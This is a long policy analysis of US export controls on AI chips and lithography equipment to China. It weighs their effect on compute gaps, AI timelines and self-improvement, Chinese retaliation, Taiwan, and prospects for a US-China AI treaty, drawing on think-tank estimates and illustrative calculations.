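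He estimates that the machines China already has could support at most about a tenth of American AI chip production through 2035, even if China used them for nothing else. If China keeps importing machines at the recent rate, it could approach parity within ten years. ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls* reports a larger gap projected by Brown's think tank: if tool exports stopped immediately, China could be making roughly one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. The think tank supports such a ban, and ten-year forecasts are uncertain, but the projected difference between continuing and stopping exports is large. That difference helps explain why Rhodium Group's projected compute gap for 2030 varies so much with Chinese output.

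### How far the Netherlands and Japan go

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reportedly reached an informal agreement on lithography in January 2023. The Dutch government, which already blocked EUV exports, then began to require licences for the most advanced immersion machines. It didn't extend the controls to more immersion models and inspection tools until September 2024, and Chinese companies used the delay to stock up on equipment.

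The remaining gap is in slightly older machines, such as ASML's NXT:1980i, which can still make the kind of chips Huawei uses. According to CNAS (2025), the existing rules bar sales of these machines only to named companies, so most Chinese buyers can get them. Ball says some buyers declare an ordinary use and then store the machines or move them to advanced production lines. The machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, and ASML services them in China.

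Japan restricts exports of a broad range of chipmaking equipment, but its controls don't fully match the American ones. For example, Epoch AI lists American restrictions on Lam Research's machines for etching the vertical connections in stacked chips, but no equivalent Japanese restriction on Tokyo Electron's. Most of the machines that bond stacked chips together face no export controls in any country. Huawei plans to use bonded, stacked chips from 2030 to put more transistors in each AI chip without EUV.

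The MATCH Act would ban both sales and servicing of immersion machines for China. It would set a period for negotiating with allies, then require the United States to act alone. Washington could probably do so, because ASML's light sources come from Cymer, its California subsidiary. But ASML's revenue from China was nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its total, so the Dutch have a lot to lose. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that Washington's shifts in chip policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan to plan. Asking allies to give up machine sales is also awkward while Washington approves sales of the chips themselves.

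The self-reliance objection applies to equipment too. Fouquet warns that total denial invites a country to "double down or triple down on development". China has begun to produce its own immersion machines, with five planned for 2026 and about 20 for 2027, according to The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage*. But these are meant for less advanced chips and wouldn't come close to replacing 90 imports a year. The record with EUV is also encouraging for supporters of a ban. Seven years after the Netherlands blocked the first sale, Epoch AI still doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030. In 2019, CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, and that prediction has held up fairly well so far.

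### Selling older chips or renting newer ones

Some people hope for a compromise that gives China enough American compute to discourage self-reliance but not enough to catch up. The United States could sell chips a generation behind its best, or let Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud companies.

| Policy | Demand for Chinese chips | China's compute today | American leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
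| No sales or rentals | Highest | Lowest | Can offer future access |
| Sales of older chips | Lower if sales are large and Beijing permits them | Higher for as long as the chips last | Can stop future sales |
| Rentals through American cloud companies | Somewhat lower, mainly for training | Higher while access lasts | Can end access at any time |

Selling China a small number of older chips, such as H200s, would take few customers from Huawei as long as Huawei has more orders than it can fill. Selling enough to hurt Huawei would also greatly increase China's compute. The H200-class chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 have at least as much computing power as everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to make that year, and the 2 million that were ordered would have had more than twice as much.

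A policy of dependence would also require raising the export limit every time Huawei improves its chips. Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters to early 2027 and says it will double the performance of the last one, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). That would make it about as fast as the H200, so Nvidia would have to offer something better to stay attractive. The AI OVERWATCH Act would prevent that by forbidding exports of chips more powerful than the H200.

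Renting chips to Chinese companies gives the United States more leverage than selling them, because American companies keep the chips and can see who their customers are. Beijing may also accept rentals more readily than imports, since it has told Chinese companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their overseas operations. Huawei would lose some demand from companies training new models but keep much of the market for running models inside China.

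But rentals would let Chinese developers use the newest chips, and a company that trains a model on them keeps the model after its access ends. Rentals therefore make much more sense as a way to put pressure on China later than as a way to delay Chinese AI now, which is what most safety advocates who support the controls want.

### The cost to American companies

Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025) reports that Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter when the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 without a grace period. Nvidia couldn't sell the chips to anyone else. Huang has also estimated that China's AI chip market would be worth $50 billion in 2026.

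That figure overstates what Nvidia loses. Nvidia would have had to share the Chinese market with local companies, and it can sell most of its standard chips to other customers because demand elsewhere is so strong. It reported record revenue in the same quarter as the write-off, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chip sales to grow from 4.5 million in 2025 to 5.9 million in 2026. The loss would matter more if the global shortage of AI chips ended.

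Critics also worry that lower sales will leave less money for research, which could eventually end the United States' lead. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank in Washington, estimates that losing access to China's commercial markets would reduce American chipmakers' revenue, but it modeled a much broader break with China than a ban on advanced AI chips. There seems to be no direct evidence that the controls have reduced American chipmakers' research spending, and Nvidia's new products show no sign of a slowdown. Toolmakers are probably more vulnerable. Some depend heavily on Chinese customers, and a new Chinese factory that can't get lithography machines won't need other chipmaking equipment either.

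In the long run, Nvidia could also lose customers outside China if Huawei becomes a serious exporter. By mid-2025, the only known plan to use Huawei's chips abroad was for 3,000 of them in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. Huawei has little reason to export chips while it can't meet demand at home.

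## Does the case depend on when powerful AI arrives?

The case for export controls depends a lot on when powerful AI arrives. Chip controls work within about two years and equipment controls within about five, so together they could matter for powerful AI that arrives at almost any time from 2028 to the late 2030s. This weakens the critics' argument that new controls will come too late to affect who builds powerful AI if it arrives soon, and that if it arrives much later, China will already have its own chip industry and the controls will have done nothing but encourage it. If powerful AI does arrive soon, how much the controls matter depends on whether AI that improves AI would make a lead of months decisive, and there is little evidence on that.

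### Manheim's dilemma and Grunewald's reply

David Manheim, a policy researcher, made a version of this argument in 2025. If AI takes off soon, he wrote, the location of the chips is already settled, because new chip factories and power plants wouldn't make a difference before 2028. If AI only adds a few percentage points a year to economic growth, the countries that use it most will benefit most, and chips will go to whoever pays the most for them. In a later comment he added that if AI takes off after 2035, Chinese investment will "swamp" Western production.

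Erich Grunewald, who researches chip controls, replied that Manheim had lumped together policies that work at different speeds. A developer needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 months to train a model on them and refine it. A change in chip controls therefore affects Chinese models after one to two years, or two and a half if both steps are slow. The effect on how widely developers can run their existing models comes even sooner.

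Equipment controls take longer because they first have to affect what factories produce. SMIC lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and Grunewald thinks the damage was apparent by 2023. He estimated that new equipment controls in 2025 would reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect Chinese models around 2030. Controls on fast memory and chip-design software probably fall in between.

Manheim accepted both delays and agreed that he had oversimplified by dividing timelines into short and long. He also accepted that renting computing power is a poorer substitute for owning chips than he had assumed. He now thought chip export controls would probably matter, though he remained unconvinced about policies on where chips are made.

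Manheim didn't concede that equipment controls help if AI arrives soon. Grunewald had cited forecasters who expected AI to outperform the best human programmers by about 2029 or the early 2030s. Manheim pointed out that if the earlier date is right, restrictions that only begin to work in 2030 are irrelevant. He also still thought that fighting over hardware could do more harm than good if the main danger is losing control of AI.

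They also disagreed about the 2030s. Grunewald expected the controls to limit China's compute well into that decade and perhaps into the 2040s. He noted that SMEE, a Chinese lithography company founded 23 years earlier, still hadn't produced an immersion machine. That example is somewhat weaker now that China has begun to produce its own. But according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, the Chinese machines rely on parts from Japan and perform worse than ASML's.

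Grunewald has the stronger argument on chips. The delays he describes apply only to changes in policy, and controls that began in 2022 already affect how much compute China has today. Taking away chips that developers already use should also work faster than blocking new ones, because a block has no effect until the new chips would have arrived. Within weeks of the November rule, there were reports that Chinese developers might delay their next models, which is consistent with a faster effect.

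### The same dilemma with a different answer

In *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (March 2025), the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, agrees with Manheim that controls could backfire if powerful AI is ten or more years away, but considers the case for them strongest if it arrives within two to three years. ICLE argues that China would then have too few chips to use the best models widely in its economy and armed forces, even if it copied them.

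This is compatible with Grunewald's delays, because two to three years is just long enough for a change in chip controls to work. It also explains why supporters were in a hurry. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and wrote that the "strategic window for export controls is now".

ICLE doesn't choose between the two scenarios, but it describes a compromise proposed by the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who would drop the controls on chips and tighten those on chipmaking equipment. Thompson's plan makes sense if powerful AI is at least five years away. If it arrives in 2028, his plan would give China more chips when they matter most, and the equipment controls would have barely begun to work.

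The slow scenario also carries a risk that Manheim didn't discuss. China needs chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which gives it a reason not to start a war that could destroy those factories. Controls that cut China off from the chips weaken that reason, and ICLE warns that China's dependence may be impossible to restore once it makes good chips itself. The longer the controls last before powerful AI arrives, the more this risk counts against them.

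### Why compute matters if AI does the research

By late 2026, the argument had shifted from when powerful AI would arrive to what happens when AI begins to build its successors. Rhodium Group describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from using AI to write code and make chips run more efficiently, which AI companies have done for years, to models building their successors without human help. It thinks full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be near, and that the central question is whether it would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually.

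Compute matters so much in the first case because it determines how many AI researchers a developer can run at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies employ only thousands of people. If an American developer can run 3 million AI researchers, a Chinese developer with the same model and a sixth of the compute can run only 500,000.

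A larger AI workforce helps much less if people still do part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can perform (capability) from how much research it does per unit of compute (efficiency). Improving efficiency alone eventually achieves little, because the tasks AI can't do limit the pace of research.

Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the work on a new model, and the leader's chips let it do that part 60 times as fast as people could. A follower with a sixth of the compute does it 10 times as fast. Both do the remaining 10 per cent at human speed. Taking the original duration as 1, the new durations are:

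- leader: 0.1 + 0.9/60 = 0.115, or 8.7 times as fast as before
- follower: 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19, or 5.3 times as fast

So the sixfold advantage in compute makes the leader only about 1.7 times as fast as the follower. If AI could do all the work, the leader would be six times as fast. These numbers are invented, and doubling the number of AI researchers probably wouldn't double the speed of research. But the example shows why the compute gap matters so much to people who expect full automation soon.

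Faster progress also makes a lead of a few months larger. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, a developer six months ahead has about 3.9 times as much as its follower (the square root of 15). If self-improvement let the leader fit three years of such progress into those six months, it would have 15^3, or about 3,400, times as much. The follower might accelerate in the same way six months later, so the lead would be decisive only if the leader used that time to secure a lasting advantage.

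Critics can also cite self-improvement as an argument against relying on chip controls. If self-improvement makes AI software a thousand times as efficient, a developer with 1,000 chips could do what today takes a million. Once the new methods leaked, the controls would still limit how many copies of a dangerous system China could run, but they could no longer stop China from building one. This is one reason Amodei wants a speed limit on self-improvement at home in addition to chip export controls.

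### Is AI progress feeding on itself?

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the two cases using a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose an improvement makes the next model 10 per cent better than it would have been. If the number is 0.5, that improvement leads to further gains of 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, for a total of about 20 per cent including the original 10. If it is 1.2, the further gains are 12 per cent, 14.4 per cent and so on, and they keep growing until something changes the number.

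Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Chip controls take one to two years to affect Chinese models, so if governments wait for clear signs of acceleration before tightening them, the effect may come only after the critical period.

The best attempt to measure the feedback is a rough calculation by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. It suggests that current feedback can't sustain an acceleration by itself but seems to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI could get better at tests of AI research without getting better at other valuable work. Their estimate is uncertain, partly because researchers have no agreed measure of how much AI research is automated (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

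Amodei is the most prominent supporter of the fast view, and his case for pacing rests partly on the acceleration he saw in the summer of 2026. His company can observe its own research directly, but outsiders can't easily check the claim. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. Those rates are very fast, but a constant doubling time is not evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration.

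Fist and colleagues think the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They still want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time to manage the risks. Saif Khan told ChinaTalk in October that some people expect full automation in perhaps a year and want all the key decisions made by then. He doubts this and expects many of the big decisions to come in the next five to ten years.

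Rhodium Group cites Jensen Huang as an example of the slow view, because he regards self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites a more specific argument from the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that diminishing returns or other basic limits will prevent runaway self-improvement. China also seems to be planning for gradual progress, since its strategy would be reckless if a one-year lead could become permanent. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Beijing expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production and accepts models one to two years behind in the meantime, while it concentrates on using AI in factories and weapons.

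The gap between American and Chinese models gives the fast view little support so far. In July 2025, CNAS (2025) predicted that an advantage in compute would reinforce itself and that the capability gap would widen as the controls took effect. Over a year later, most measurements still put Chinese models four to eight months behind. Copying may have hidden a larger gap, and older data wouldn't show feedback that is only now getting stronger, but no one has yet shown that the lead is already compounding.

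### What controls could still achieve

If powerful AI arrives later, chipmaking equipment matters more than chips, and China already has a lot of it. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* reports an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that Chinese chipmakers imported 343 immersion lithography machines between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 are ASML NXT:1980i models, which are good enough to make Huawei's AI chips. Nobody outside China knows how many of the machines still work, and outsiders can't verify the figures from ASML's accounts.

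Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* reports the same think tank's estimate that one NXT:1980i could support production of more than 100,000 of Huawei's 910C chips a year if a factory had enough of the other equipment. At that rate, all 270 machines could support more than 27 million, many times what Huawei makes now. A ban on new machines would therefore have little effect until China removed its other bottlenecks, and Grunewald's five years may be too short for lithography. A ban on spare parts and servicing could work sooner, because the machines need regular specialist maintenance.

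The other limit is how soon China can make its own lithography machines. The bank UBS expects China to mass-produce immersion machines in two to five years and EUV machines in about ten years, according to the Russian site CNews. Nick Brown told ChinaTalk that Chinese immersion machines good enough for AI chips won't be available in large numbers until the 2030s. CSIS cautions that China may find another route to advanced chips instead of repeating the steps from immersion machines to EUV.

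Since nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment call for different timing. The United States can tighten chip controls later, though it can't recall chips it has already sold. It has to decide on equipment controls at least five years before it needs the results. The table below is the author's inference from these delays, not a published forecast, and assumes that Washington acts in early 2027.

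| Arrival of powerful AI | What chip controls could still achieve | What equipment controls could still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| About 2028 | Existing controls provide most of the benefit. Cutting off rented and smuggled chips in 2027 could still reduce the number of AI researchers China can run. | Almost nothing from a ban on new machines. A servicing ban might slightly reduce China's chip output. |
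| About 2032 | Probably their largest effect, if enforcement lasts and Chinese chip output grows slowly. | A ban could be starting to affect Chinese models, and would help chip controls stay useful. |
| About 2040 | Little direct effect from today's controls, since chips sold in the 2020s will be obsolete. Later controls would matter only if Chinese chips were still scarce or much worse. | More than chip controls. A ban could hold back Chinese production into the mid-2030s, but China may have its own EUV machines by about 2036. |

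## Do controls make the race with China worse?

The controls seem to have made Beijing more suspicious of American intentions, and China has answered some of them by restricting minerals that American industry needs. But they haven't stopped the two governments from cooperating on small things. China and the United States held official talks on AI in September 2026, and their presidents discussed AI again in November, three days after BIS issued a major new chip rule. It is much less clear whether the controls would obstruct a treaty limiting AI, because the two countries don't appear to have tried to negotiate one.

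### How controls could feed the rivalry

Critics worry that the controls will make China race harder. If China can't buy chips, its government may conclude that the United States wants to keep it weak. It would then have reason to treat AI as a contest it must win, spend more on catching up and distrust any American proposal to slow down. Chinese developers, who are already behind, may skip safety tests to save time.

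Chinese officials describe the controls as hostile. After the remote access rule, a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry called Dario Amodei's September essay, which combined a slowdown with strict chip controls, "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The ministry treated a company head's essay as evidence of government policy, although President Trump had rejected the essay's main proposal.

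The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, also asked three Chinese researchers about the essay. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics specialist in Shenzhen, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation. His point applies to American safety advocates as much as to American hawks, since both describe AI in these terms.

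Statements in state media are weak evidence of what China's leaders privately believe. The controls may have persuaded more Chinese officials that the United States would never let China catch up, but they didn't start the rivalry. In 2017, five years before the first chip rule, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

There is little evidence that the controls have made Chinese developers less careful, but no one seems to have compared their safety work before and after the controls. Players who fell behind in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to take more risks, but models of the race differ on whether a weak follower neglects safety or gives up. Few Chinese developers publish safety tests, and a chip shortage could make this worse, because testing uses the same chips as training and serving customers.

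### Retaliation with minerals

The claim that controls invite retaliation has better support. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard materials to the United States. Many observers saw the ban as a response to President Biden's expanded restrictions on chip technology and equipment, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need these materials, and China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium.

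Some of China's mineral restrictions were not about chips. China imposed controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs. It widened them that October, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to affiliates of the companies on it. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed on a truce that suspended both the October controls and the affiliates rule for a year. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back down. The affiliates rule covered far more than AI chips, but the episode shows that Beijing can sometimes get an American export control suspended.

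Beijing has so far been more restrained about the remote access rule. The day after BIS issued it, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). This went further than in June, when the ministry only urged Washington to correct its practices after an earlier attempt to close chip loopholes (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). But a week after the threat, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban by two months, to 27 January 2027.

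Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, described the extension as goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that it roughly matches the end of the trade truce on 10 January, and that China's general licensing requirements remain. China still forbids sales to the American military. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence under the new rule, so Beijing can wait to see how strictly BIS enforces it before deciding whether to retaliate.

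For people who support the controls on safety grounds, the main danger of retaliation is that the US might trade the controls away for minerals and get nothing that makes AI safer.

### Taiwan's factories

The International Center for Law & Economics warns that cutting China off from TSMC's chips weakens one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory. If Beijing thought American AI was about to gain a lasting advantage, the controls could even give it a reason to stop chip production there with a blockade, since that would slow American developers more than Chinese ones.

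If strict enforcement removed most of China's supply of American-designed chips, Chinese AI developers would lose little from a halt in production at TSMC, while American companies would still depend on TSMC for most of their new chips.

This does change incentives, but there is no good public evidence that it affects Beijing's plans for Taiwan. China's claim to the island is decades older than the AI industry, and a war would endanger most of China's foreign trade. Taiwan also sells China many ordinary chips that the AI controls don't cover. The argument would be more worrying if China's leaders came to believe that a lead of a few months in AI could become permanent.

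Ales Ziegler, a critic of the controls who is neither American nor Chinese, thinks they weaken a deterrent to war. The United States cuts off much of its trade with aggressors such as Russia, which gives other countries a reason to avoid aggression, but the controls treat China partly like an aggressor in peacetime. A supporter who works on export control policy replied that countries routinely restrict sales of fighter jets, nuclear technology and satellite parts to rivals they otherwise trade with. Ziegler considers AI chips more like steel or oil, because most of their uses are civilian.

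The supporter's argument is more convincing here. The United States has kept an arms embargo on China since 1989 without treating it as an outcast, and China still has far more trade to lose in a war than it has already lost.

### Would a wider lead make a treaty harder?

Ziegler's main argument is about a treaty to pause AI development, which he thinks countries should seek immediately if superintelligence may be close. He expects China to reject any treaty that keeps it behind, just as the United States would. The Chinese government teaches that foreign powers exploited a technologically backward China for a century after the First Opium War, and is determined never to let that happen again. China has also caught up in many industries since 1990. Ziegler doubts that China would need more than a decade to match today's American AI, so he sees no good reason for its leaders to accept second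 place.

He concludes that the race will probably either continue, perhaps with shared rules such as a ban on autonomous weapons, or end in a treaty that sets the same ceiling for both countries. An equal ceiling at today's American level would require the United States to stop and let China catch up. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, widening the compute gap from sixfold to twelvefold would lengthen that wait from about 8 to 11 months, by the earlier lag formula (ln R / ln G). American politicians would then have to give up a larger advantage, which is harder to defend to voters.

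The supporter replied that China will agree to a joint pause only if it expects to lose the race otherwise. On this view, the United States should relax its controls as part of a treaty and not before, just as countries disarm under an arms control agreement.

Ziegler and the supporter could both be right, because a wider lead makes China keener on a treaty and the United States less keen. Suppose each country values its own success at 1, the other's success at 0.2 and a disaster at 0. Under a treaty with equal limits, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent and either country is equally likely to come out ahead. The treaty is then worth 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.54 to each. The value of racing depends on how likely China is to win and how dangerous the race is:

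| China's chance of winning | Risk of disaster in a race | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Who prefers the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 0.48 | 0.36 | Both |
| 10% | 30% | 0.64 | 0.20 | Only China |
| 10% | 50% | 0.46 | 0.14 | Both |

If export controls cut China's chance of winning from 40 to 10 per cent, the United States no longer wants the treaty, as Ziegler fears. If the race is also more dangerous, as in the last row, the United States wants the treaty despite its large lead. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a wide lead prevents an equal treaty mainly when the United States thinks racing is fairly safe.

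In the middle row, both countries would still gain from an unequal treaty that gave China, say, a 30 per cent chance of coming out ahead. So Ziegler's argument depends heavily on his claim that China would refuse such a treaty even if it expected to lose the race. The claim has some historical support, since China has long refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons on the grounds that its own arsenal is much smaller. But Japan accepted unequal limits in 1922, when it agreed to about three tons of battleships for every five that the United States had. It let the treaty lapse in 1936, partly because many Japanese officers resented the ratio.

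### Leverage and trust

Ziegler accepts that chip controls could be useful leverage if the United States wanted a pause, but he points out that neither Biden nor Trump used them to seek one. He thinks the United States' general power gives it plenty of leverage over China even without the controls, but that trust is missing.

The supporter doubts that relaxing the controls would restore much trust, because most of the diplomatic damage came when the United States imposed them. Ziegler thinks it would restore some, much as share prices partly recovered after Trump partly reversed his 2025 tariffs. He also points out that Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 the United States had granted China permanent normal trade relations.

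The H200 decision was only a partial test of whether selling chips builds trust, because Beijing blocked the chips in the same month that Washington made licences easier to get. Relations improved during the year, and Trump and Xi met three times by November. But the truce on tariffs and minerals explains this at least as well as the chip sales do, so the evidence for Ziegler's view is weak.

The supporter's argument about past harm may apply to controls that have existed for years, but it doesn't show that new controls would do no further harm. The November rule prompted a new threat of countermeasures.

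### The AI dialogue and the Shenzhen summit

The United States and China have held AI dialogues while chip controls were in force. One took place in Geneva in May 2024. Another, in September 2026, was the first under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September talks. The two sides discussed AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), which gives 27 November as the date for the next round.

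On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At the same event, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for cooperation and careful management of differences. He said the two presidents wanted a relationship of respect, fairness and reciprocity (Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026). His wording supports Ziegler's view that Beijing cares about equal treatment, although diplomats often use such language.

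BIS issued the remote access rule six days later. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, and the Chinese account of their talks included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. This suggests that new controls do not quickly destroy cooperation.

The talks had modest results. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article says Biden and Xi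 had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That was two years after the first chip controls, so the controls hadn't prevented a similar agreement.

Trump then announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change, because he had argued that regulation would help China win. He had also told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, so it is hard to know how much regulation he would accept.

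These events suggest that controls don't rule out cooperation, but they hardly test Ziegler's argument about a treaty, because an incident channel and a promise about military decisions don't require either country to build less powerful AI. Both measures fit his prediction that the race might continue with a few shared rules.

Beijing's restraint may also depend on Trump. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing blames the latest curbs on divisions within his administration and therefore wants to protect its relationship with him. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University also blamed domestic pressure and rivalry between departments. If Beijing thinks Trump might still soften the controls, it has a reason to stay friendly. It could react more harshly to controls that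 Congress wrote into law, because he couldn't easily reverse them.

### What nuclear arms control suggests

Ziegler suggests that the United States and the Soviet Union may have agreed on nuclear treaties only after the Soviets had more or less caught up. That is roughly true of limits on their main weapons but not of other agreements:

| Agreement or proposal | Nuclear balance | Result |
|---|---|---|
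| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Only the US had nuclear weapons | The Soviets rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy |
| Hotline and partial test ban, 1963 | The US had roughly seven times as many warheads | A direct link between the capitals, and a ban on tests above ground and under water |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The US had roughly three times as many | Most other countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons |
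| SALT I, 1972 | The US had more warheads, the Soviets more long-range missiles | A freeze on the number of missile launchers |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Rough parity | A ban on ground-launched missiles of medium and intermediate range |

The talks between China and the United States have so far produced something like the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, but nothing like SALT I, the 1972 agreement that limited their nuclear missiles.

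The Baruch Plan failed over the same question that divides Ziegler and the supporter. The United States offered to give up its bombs once international control was working, while the Soviets wanted it to disarm first. The Americans kept their leverage, but the two sides never reached an agreement and the arms race continued.

The INF Treaty is a better example for supporters of leverage. In 1979 NATO decided to put new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. The Soviets walked out of the talks in 1983, when the missiles began to arrive, but returned in 1985 and signed the treaty in 1987. They destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the Americans did, which shows that a country ahead in one kind of weapon will sometimes accept an equal limit. The pressure made diplomacy worse at first but later gave the Americans something to trade. A new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also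 made a large difference, so pressure alone might not have worked.

Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology, including computers, to the Soviet bloc from about 1950 until after the Cold War, and signed all the treaties in the table during that time. Chip controls therefore don't make arms control impossible, though they may make negotiations less pleasant.

The comparison with the nuclear arms race is less helpful for judging how much a lead in AI is worth. Once each superpower could destroy the other, extra warheads were worth little, and neither needed to know exactly who was ahead. A lead in AI might keep its value or even grow, particularly if AI automates its own development. AI limits would also be harder to check, because satellites could count missile silos but can't show how capable a model is.

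### Chips in return for verified safeguards

Under Haydn Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, China could regain access to chips by passing an international inspection of its AI regulation, instead of waiting for American politics to change. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly gives countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology in return for inspections. The United States would keep its leverage until China agreed to the safeguards, as the supporter recommends.

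Inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Each country could declare its large data centres, and inspectors could compare the declarations with sales records, visit the sites and check the chips' locations remotely. They would also need to see safety test results and records of large training runs to check whether developers followed the rules. Companies would want inspectors to do this without getting a copy of the model, which could leak to a rival. Meters that could record a chip's work automatically are still years from widespread use.

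Undeclared chips would be the hardest problem for an agreement. By ChinaTalk's count from April 2026, Chinese-made and smuggled chips supplied almost half of China's compute. Checking only legal imports would miss both, so China would have to let inspectors into its own chip factories and the data centres that use Huawei's chips. It would have less reason to accept inspections as it made more of its own chips and foreign chips became less valuable to it.

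The same standard would have to apply to the United States, which imports most of its AI chips from Taiwan. The federal government relies largely on voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, so it might itself fail the inspection. If the United States exempted its own companies, China could fairly call the agreement unequal, and it has shown little interest in joining arms limits from a weaker position.

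Bessent and He could in principle discuss such a trade, because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. For the same reason, a tariff dispute could interrupt work on AI safety. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese business publication Caixin, suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. Belfield's inspectors would need an agreed answer before they could approve any country's rules.
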